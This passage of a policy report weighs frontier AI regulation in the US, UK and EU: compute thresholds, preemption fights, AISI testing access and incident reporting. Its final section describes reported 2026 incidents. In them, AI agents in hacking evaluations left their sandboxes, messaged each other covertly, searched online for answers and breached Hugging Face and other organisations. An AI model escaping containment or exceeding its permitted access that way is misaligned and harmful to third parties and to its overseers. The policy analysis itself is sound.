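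Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), compares all three states' laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The endorsement is notable because AEI is a free-market think tank that is usually wary of regulation. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE gives AISI or any other government tester a right to examine a model before release.

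### Which models count

California and New York both use training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, to decide which models to cover. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. For each token in training, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

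Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20 percent above the threshold. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. If the second model were a company's biggest, neither law would apply to that company.

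SB 53 also counts operations used in later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. If the company used another 6 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning for the 200-billion-parameter model, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

It's also easy to put the wrong number of parameters into the formula, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters might use 50 billion at a time. Training it on 50 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold, but someone who used the full trillion in the formula would get 3 × 10²⁶. An official who knows only a model's advertised size could be wrong by a factor of 20, so a regulator needs the developer's own records.

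The more serious problem is that compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of such outputs takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2 percent of the threshold, yet the model may pick up many of the larger model's skills. The version of RAISE that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The rewrite brought the law's definitions closer to California's, which have no such clause.

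Training methods also improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year (an illustrative rate), training a model with a particular dangerous skill might take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 but would take 3 × 10²⁵ in 2028, which is below the threshold. The measure also leaves out changes made after training, such as giving a model more time to think or a better scaffold.

The revenue test also allows a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue to train an enormous model without publishing a framework.

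Compute is still a sensible place to start. A company can estimate it before training begins, whereas a test of hacking skill needs a finished model. A high threshold also leaves out universities and most small companies. But legislators should treat compute as a first filter and let a regulator extend the rules to a smaller model when tests show that it is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier AI, would let an official adjust the thresholds, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this as a power to "increase" them. If developers keep getting more capable models from the same compute, the official will probably need to lower them.

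### The preemption dispute

Congress can preempt state AI laws, meaning it can override them with federal law. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing those laws.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard". He wanted to avoid "50 discordant State ones", in the words of the order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also created a group of Justice Department lawyers to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them.

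An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike it down. Its lawyers could argue that the state law conflicts with a federal one, but that is difficult when Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier safety. They could also argue that California is burdening trade between the states. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. A developer might have a better chance arguing that the First Amendment prevents the state from forcing it to publish its views on catastrophic risk.

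The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested in September 2025 that it might use its powers to override state AI laws. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and 23 others objected in a joint letter (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The commission regulates telephone networks and broadcasters, so it would have to explain why its authority covers safety plans for AI models.

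New York's governor still signed RAISE eight days after the order. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states, particularly those that need the broadband money, but SB 53 and RAISE were both still law at the end of the year.

Congress could settle the dispute, and its members have written several proposals for doing so. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

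The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors, is much more substantial. It would make large developers publish a framework and pay for an annual independent audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed body to check continuously whether their safeguards were adequate. The maximum penalty for most violations would be $1 million a day, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model in an emergency.

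In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as the targets. States would keep their laws on child protection, on how businesses use AI and on their own purchasing. Attorneys general who opted in could help enforce the federal rules.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it too would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports nationwide but would let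 states demand more (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

These bills all have little time left, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking for comments on the outline in late November.

### One national rule or several state ones

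Obernolte and his cosponsors argue that one federal standard would spare developers a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. A developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up making policy for the whole country, including voters who have no say in its elections. The federal government also has the NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks and classified benchmarks, which no state can match.

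The patchwork argument was fairly weak in 2026 because New York rewrote its law to match California's, so a company that publishes a framework in one state has done most of what the other requires. The argument will get stronger if Becerra signs something like the November recommendations. California could then ban a training method that federal law allows, and a company could hardly obey the ban in only one state.

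Supporters of state action can point out that SB 53 has been binding for eleven months, while Congress has produced only drafts. California also learned what a transparency law misses, and its officials proposed fixes within a year. If Congress had banned state AI laws in 2025, American developers would have had no legal duty to publish a safety plan.

The disagreement crosses party lines. Trahan, a Democrat, accepts preemption, while Maloy, a Republican, wants room for Utah to set its own rules. They differ mostly over how far to trust the federal government to enforce a good law. On paper the FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53, because it has audits and daily penalties. But a future commerce secretary could enforce it weakly, and state legislatures would then be unable to pass stricter rules of their own. Congress could lower this risk by making preemption expire unless it votes for renewal.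 It could also keep state laws in force until the federal rules take effect, since the act gives officials 180 days just to write the main ones.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Among the most drastic is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

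If it became law, the act could impose stronger requirements than any other measure discussed here, because it could stop a training run that the developer considered safe. It would not reach laboratories in China or open-weight models already released. Much would depend on the list of precursor traits, since a broad list would catch useful products and a narrow one might miss a dangerous system.

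The bill has no binding force yet. Sanders was still campaigning for a ban in early December, but in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban is close to what California's agencies have recommended, and it has a better chance of passing than a general pause. Companies already use AI for a good deal of their research, so a regulator would still have to decide how much AI involvement counts as self-improvement.

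### What existing law can compel

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the commission had opened its inquiry that summer. On 26 October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

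The FTC can therefore obtain internal company documents that AISI and MPs can't. If a company refuses to hand over a warning about a model, for example, the commission can ask a judge to order it to. If the commission finds that a company misled customers about safety, it can sue or negotiate a settlement, and its settlements often require outside audits for 20 years. It has also made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

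But the commission has to connect its case to consumers. It could plausibly act against a company that advertised strong safeguards while knowing they had failed. It would have a harder time acting over an unreleased model that hacked another company's website, unless the hack also harmed consumers. It also can't use a case against one developer to make all developers submit to testing before release.

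A political complication is that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to deal with AI. The evidence that the FTC is singling out Anthropic is thin. Anthropic warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and it is the only company the FTC has named as receiving demands for testimony. But the commission says people at other companies received them too, and OpenAI got the same sort of demand for documents.

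State attorneys general can use similar consumer laws without waiting for federal action. Tech Policy Press reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young people and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

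If the states win, judges could order OpenAI to pay penalties, change its marketing and redesign parts of the product. Even before a verdict, the states' lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. But a case like this can take years, and because it concerns a chatbot that millions of people already use, it gives the states little control over a model that OpenAI is still training. The suits would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, which leaves generally applicable state laws in place, so a developer that won federal preemption could still face suits from state attorneys general over what it tells its customers.

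## Deciding whether Britain should legislate alone

A British law on frontier AI would mostly bind American companies, which could respond by leaving the British market. On 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave this as his reason for rejecting a law. Several parliamentary committees and researchers still want one.

Ministers have three main options. They can leave AISI as it is, testing the models that developers choose to send. They can ask Parliament to give AISI statutory powers, so that a developer selling in Britain would have to provide a model on request. Or they can create a separate regulator, which would hold the legal powers and call on AISI for technical work.

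A separate regulator would take longer to set up, but it might protect AISI's relationship with the companies. OpenAI switched off its models' cyber safeguards so that AISI could test the models properly. The company might be less helpful if AISI could fine it for the results. Britain already separates investigation from regulation in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can ground them. The investigators still have a legal right to examine the wreckage. AISI could likewise have a legal right to test models without the power to punish companies.

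### Three proposals for a law

On 13 July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, proposed a separate regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute praised AISI's technical skill but found that AISI depended on voluntary cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action. The power to set release conditions goes well beyond access, because a regulator could, for example, restrict sales of a model like Mythos to vetted customers.

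In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, also called for a new regulator and a dedicated AI Bill. The committee was mostly worried about how people use AI. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, or flags workers for discipline without good reason. It wants Parliament to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to their risk. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the new body would regulate the entire AI supply chain.

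A regulator with that remit would spend much of its time on prisons, employers and the police, and would need staff who can detect discrimination. Testing whether a model can take over a computer network requires people with different skills, like those at AISI. One body could hire both, but a regulator designed to detect discrimination won't automatically be good at testing models.

The human rights committee found that developers have too much freedom to pass legal responsibility on to the organisations that use their models, and this point applies to both jobs. A hospital that buys access to a closed model can't inspect its weights or retrain it, so the hospital can do little to prevent a fault that began in training.

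Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689, 18 November 2026), the committee's report, found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. California's SB 53 or the European Union's AI Act at least partly addresses most of them.

| Gap in Britain | Nearest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | California defines catastrophic risk, but companies set their own thresholds |
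| 2. No statutory power to get access to models | The European Commission can demand access to evaluate a model |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | The EU's voluntary code asks companies to use outside evaluators in many cases |
| 4. Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | California requires summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| 5. No safety evidence before release | California requires a public report by the time of release |
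| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | California and the EU both require reports |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release, as with open weights | The EU applies its risk duties to the most powerful open-weight models |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | General consumer and product law |
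| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | California protects employees who report serious dangers |

The committee wants the government, advised by scientists and accountable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept. At the moment each developer decides for itself. AISI can measure how much a model helps untrained people to write a virology protocol, but it cannot determine by experiment how much help is too much, because that depends on how much danger people will tolerate in return for the model's benefits. Under the committee's proposal, a minister would have to publish a threshold and defend it. This is uncomfortable, which may help to explain why no government has offered to do it.

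The committee thinks Britain may need five approaches together:

1. targeted laws and regulations for known risks
2. a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
3. a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies
4. criminal offences for people who misuse models to cause harm
5. international cooperation and a convention on AI safety

A targeted rule specifies exactly what a company must do, but it can go out of date within months, as AISI's cyber tests have. A general duty lasts longer. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, British employers must protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, so an inspector can act on a new kind of machine without waiting for a new rule. But a developer under a general duty may not know whether it has complied until a court decides. Combining the two, as the committee suggests, makes sense. The committee also asked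 the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together, and for regulation flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

The committee concedes to ministers that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction.

### How the government's position changed

Before the summer's incidents, the government's main worry about a law was that it would go out of date. According to a UK Parliament transcript, the government told the human rights committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the way the technology was developing.

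On 3 August Narayan told Reuters that Britain would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing was no longer enough to protect the public. He had reason to be satisfied with voluntary testing at the time. Sandle, who interviewed him, reported him as saying that AISI could test almost every Western frontier model before deployment and that only the United States had similar access.

Within weeks, events tested that condition. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Her letter was published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). By then AISI had missed Mythos 5.1. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range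 of potential interventions under consideration". The next day, the press reported the White House's request to withhold models from AISI.

More than 70 MPs and peers went much further, asking Burnham to back Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. Sobel is the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

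At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even if Narayan were right, copyright law would only discourage companies from training models in Britain. It would not stop them from selling a dangerous model there that they had trained abroad.

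In October the government moved towards legislation. Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and, on the same day, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the state could not rely solely on developers to assess their own models. He said the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal better with AI hacking and loss of control. The Bill protects essential services such as energy, health and drinking water.

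The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece opposing the amendment, describes it as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse. The amendment could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used the developer's model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more mildly, as helping the government to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would still have to consult industry and make secondary legislation, so passing the amendment would not by itself force any developer to test a model.

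On 6 December, Reynolds told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. If Smith has described the October amendment correctly, only seven weeks earlier the government had asked Parliament for a power to require testing. The two positions are compatible, because ministers could hold a power over suppliers of essential services without making every developer submit every model. But Reynolds's objection would also apply to that power, since using it could annoy the US government.

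He was also speaking a day after Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to models before commercial release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She wanted such testing to become standard worldwide and did not need to say which country should legislate first.

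### Reynolds's argument

Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, quotes Reynolds as worrying about what would happen if Britain took a legal step and, "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". He also said that no single country could pass such a law, and that having rules but no players to regulate was as bad as having players but no rules.

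Reynolds's case depends on three claims: that a law would lead developers or Washington to withhold models, that one country's law would not work, and that Britain would lose more than it gained. He also spoke of "access", which a law could affect quite differently for customers and for testers. Customers, such as banks and hospitals, need the finished product, while testers at AISI need an unreleased model, often without its safeguards. Reynolds seemed to be talking about customers, but Constantin also relays a *Guardian* report that officials fear AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator is created.

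A developer that withdrew from Britain would lose all its revenue there. Developers have threatened to leave markets before. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the draft AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI did support some regulation, and was publicly advocating licences for powerful models that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

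AISI's access is easier to lose, because a developer gives up very little by ending it. The developer can send fewer versions of a model, send them later, or make its engineers less available, and still sell all its products in Britain. A statutory right of access would stop developers from refusing outright, but the law would have to specify which versions AISI can demand. Otherwise a developer could send only the commercial version.

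### What happened under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the best available test of whether companies abandon a market that regulates them. It places two levels of duty on companies that offer general-purpose models there. All these companies must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data, though some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

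Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, so the developer of a model trained with 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations would have to meet these duties in the EU, but the model would fall outside California's SB 53.

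These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

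A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act. For open-weight models, the code concentrates on safeguards before release because developers can't easily monitor misuse afterwards, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains.

The EU does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model or to send each new model to a government laboratory. Narayan's claim in August about AISI's access is awkward for supporters of a law, because it means that Britain had routine early access without a statute, while the EU's statute had not secured such access. The Commission has stronger powers once a company has released a model, but AISI often learns of the model's dangers sooner.

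*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, has the best figures on how often AI models reach Europe late or not at all. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld roughly 41 releases (11 percent) in the EU and 26 (7 percent) in Britain.

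GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, especially where companies had trained on personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. Smith uses the 7 percent figure to argue against the October amendment, but those delays happened without a British law on frontier AI, and most were unrelated to testing for danger.

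The delays were also usually not serious. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a broad index of AI capabilities. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was ranked first, though European developers could build applications with it from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay any public releases in either market.

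These figures help the case for a law, but they don't settle it. GovAI's data cover only ten months of the Act's duties and none of its enforcement. They also show more delays in the EU than in Britain, although the two have similar data protection laws. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. A British testing law could therefore have quite different effects depending on who ran it. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers in both places should take account of the risk of delays.

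The EU also has about 450 million people, compared with about 69 million in Britain, so a company might accept rules from the EU that it would not accept from Britain. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 study of Britain's options, warns that companies may leave the British market if Parliament imposes requirements they do not already meet elsewhere. This seems right, and Parliament could lower the risk by asking for the safety documents that companies already prepare for the European Commission. Companies could comply with little more than an email, whereas a new British testing scheme would require much more work.

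### What Washington might do

Reynolds's argument about the American government is stronger. In December 2025 the United States paused its technology agreement with Britain, partly over British digital regulation, so it might well retaliate against a law on American AI models.

But Washington has also restricted access when there was no such law. In June it imposed the export restrictions that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 from foreign users. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), legal commentators saw this as the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to a running model rather than on chips or model weights. The restrictions applied to foreign users whether or not their countries regulated AI. In September the White House asked companies to withhold models from AISI. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to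 European access than regulation.

Britain's restraint therefore didn't protect its customers or its testers. But Washington could still interrupt access more often or for longer if Britain passed a law. Britain got its access back in October after Narayan lobbied the administration, and a law that Trump disliked could have made that lobbying harder. Reynolds could reasonably say that the government has just seen how quickly access can disappear and shouldn't give Washington another reason to cut it.

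A British statute could also require a company to do something American law forbids. Suppose AISI had a legal right to access a model and the Commerce Department issued an export order forbidding the developer to share it. The company would almost certainly obey the American order, and might stop selling the model in Britain to avoid breaking British law. Parliament could prevent this by excusing companies from complying when a binding foreign order forbids it. An informal request from the White House, like the one in September, would not excuse them. Companies would then have a legal reason to ask the American government for a formal order, and it would have to decide whether to issue one against an ally.

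### What one country can enforce

According to Constantin, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britain does this with many foreign products. A company that makes a medicine in New Jersey needs a licence to sell it in Britain. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a foreign platform up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In 2023 Britain's competition authority blocked Microsoft's purchase of Activision, another American company, and allowed it only after Microsoft gave up some of the rights to stream Activision's games. The European Commission had approved the original deal.

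So one country can pass and enforce such a law. Reynolds is right about the narrower point that Britain can't slow AI development around the world by itself, and a law meant to do that would probably fail. But much of the evidence against that kind of law doesn't apply to a much less ambitious one that requires tests of models sold in Britain.

Even so, a law on sales protects British customers from a faulty product but does not stop a criminal abroad from using a model bought in the United States to attack a British hospital. If a developer released a model in the United States on 1 March and in Britain on 1 April, after AISI had tested it, British companies would lose a month of use, while the criminal could use it from 1 March.

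Parliament could try to fix this by requiring developers to send a model to AISI before releasing it anywhere, as a condition of ever selling it in Britain. This would be far more useful for national security, but it would also look much more like British control over an American product launch, which Washington would resent most.

Britain also couldn't reach a model that a foreign developer used only for its own research, even though that is the use that worries AISI's directors. A British law could require a company that sells in Britain to describe its internal use of AI, but inspectors could not enter a data centre in Texas at will to check the description. Chinese developers who publish weights and have no British business would have little reason to respond.

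### What Britain could lose and gain

*Guardrails for growth* gives figures that help to estimate the rough cost of delay. It cites OECD estimates that AI could raise Britain's annual productivity growth by between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points. Each year of that extra growth would add about £12 billion to annual output at the bottom of the range and £38 billion at the top.

Suppose a law left Britain permanently 71 days behind, as the EU briefly was with Claude 3 Opus, and that the whole gain depended on having the newest models. Output would then be lower by about £2.3 billion to £7.4 billion a year (the upper figure is £38 billion × 71/365). The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, so the law would have to prevent between one and four attacks of that size every year to pay for itself.

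That is a high bar, but the assumptions behind it are pessimistic. Most businesses take longer than 71 days to adopt a new model, and many would manage well enough with the previous one. GovAI found no delayed public releases in early 2026. A delay of a few days, affecting one model in twenty, would cost a tiny fraction of these sums. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic. Preventing one would be worth far more than £7 billion, though nobody knows how much a British law would reduce the chance of one.

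Losing access altogether would be much worse, partly because Britain uses frontier models for cyber defence. Narayan told Parliament in October that two government pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 collections of code in 18 departments. If American companies withdrew their newest models, officials would have to do this work with weaker models while criminals used whatever they could download or steal. Reynolds is right that this is a serious danger, but he hasn't shown that a modest law would make it likely.

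The gain from a statutory right of access would also be modest most of the time, because AISI already tests nearly all Western frontier models with the companies' cooperation. The right would matter in a month like September 2026, or when a developer in a hurry offered AISI two days to test a model that needed two weeks. It would also let AISI publish an embarrassing result without fearing that the company would refuse access next time.

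### A narrower law

The evidence supports a law that is narrower than the committees want but firmer than the arrangement Reynolds defends. Parliament could give AISI a right to test any frontier model offered in Britain and leave enforcement to a separate body. The law could accept the safety documents that companies write for the EU, limit testing to a fixed period of perhaps 14 days so that it couldn't become an indefinite veto, and excuse companies bound by a foreign export order. It would not require prior approval, at least at first. The government could still pursue its proposed Manchester Compact, the agreement on AI safety it hopes to conclude during its G20 presidency in 2027.

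This would fill only some of the committee's ten gaps. It wouldn't settle who may stop a dangerous model, and AISI would still be testing some models after Americans could buy them. But it would make a refusal like the one over Mythos 5.1 illegal unless Washington had formally ordered it.

Ministers who fear Washington's reaction could ask Parliament to pass the law now, then bring it into force later. British acts often contain sections that have no effect until a minister makes an order to start them. Developers would know exactly what refusing to cooperate might lead to, and cooperative ones would face no new burden until then.

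Ministers might never make the order. In 2017 Parliament passed a law requiring age checks on pornography websites, and two years later the government abandoned the scheme without bringing it into force. An AI law could avoid this by naming an event that would bring it into force, such as a developer releasing a model in Britain after refusing to let AISI test it.

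## Getting incidents reported and stopping a dangerous model

A law that takes effect after an incident does little if ministers never hear about the incident. When an AI system hacks a hospital or a bank, a government needs to find out quickly and know whom to tell abroad, because the developer and the victim may be in different countries. If the system is still dangerous, somebody must have the legal power to make the developer stop it.

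### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that a model had entered another organisation's systems during a test of its hacking skills. In the most serious case, described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately and offline began leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages. In late May, one of them used the store to reach the internet. In July, agents stuck on very hard hacking exercises searched online for the answers. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, exploited unknown flaws in the site, and spread through its servers between 11 and 13 July. Most of the agents already had the answer but wrongly expected the marking software to require more.

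Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. The company linked the intrusion to its own activity the next day and disclosed this on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began. That was quick once OpenAI knew, but one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with an outage that the agents caused in early July didn't know how significant this behaviour was. Eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access and the disclosure.

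The first announcement was also incomplete. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the models connected. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model got into a database of several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets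 and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these intrusions happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had found all three cases by the next day, notified the victims on 27 July and published on 30 July. So at least three months passed between the first intrusion and its disclosure. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

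Much less is known about Meta's case. Meta disclosed it on 5 August, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), which says that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model got online through another misconfiguration at Irregular and exploited a flaw to breach an outside organisation. An unnamed source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta has not named the victim or revealed whether the model exposed any data, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. The date of the breach is not public, so outsiders can't work out how long Meta took to disclose it.

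AISI had a similar problem with its own tests, in which agents took unauthorised actions on GitHub and elsewhere. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AISI ran those tests from 25 to 28 July. The results became public about a week later. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted.

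It is unclear whether any law required the companies to make these disclosures. Blunt Rochester asked Meta whether it had told any federal agency and called for "disclosure obligations", which suggests that she knew of no federal duty. California's SB 53 requires a confidential report to the state, but mostly for incidents that injure or kill people. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI's agents met that description. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report.

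Older laws require companies to disclose some thefts of personal data, but the duty usually falls on the organisation that held the data. The victims in the Anthropic case could not have reported a breach they hadn't noticed.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On the night of Thursday 26 November 2026, staff detected an intrusion at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions to millions of people. The department took a range of services offline as a precaution. *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that the department called the incident a deliberate attack on Saturday. The department said it had no evidence that the attackers had compromised personal details, and payments continued as normal.

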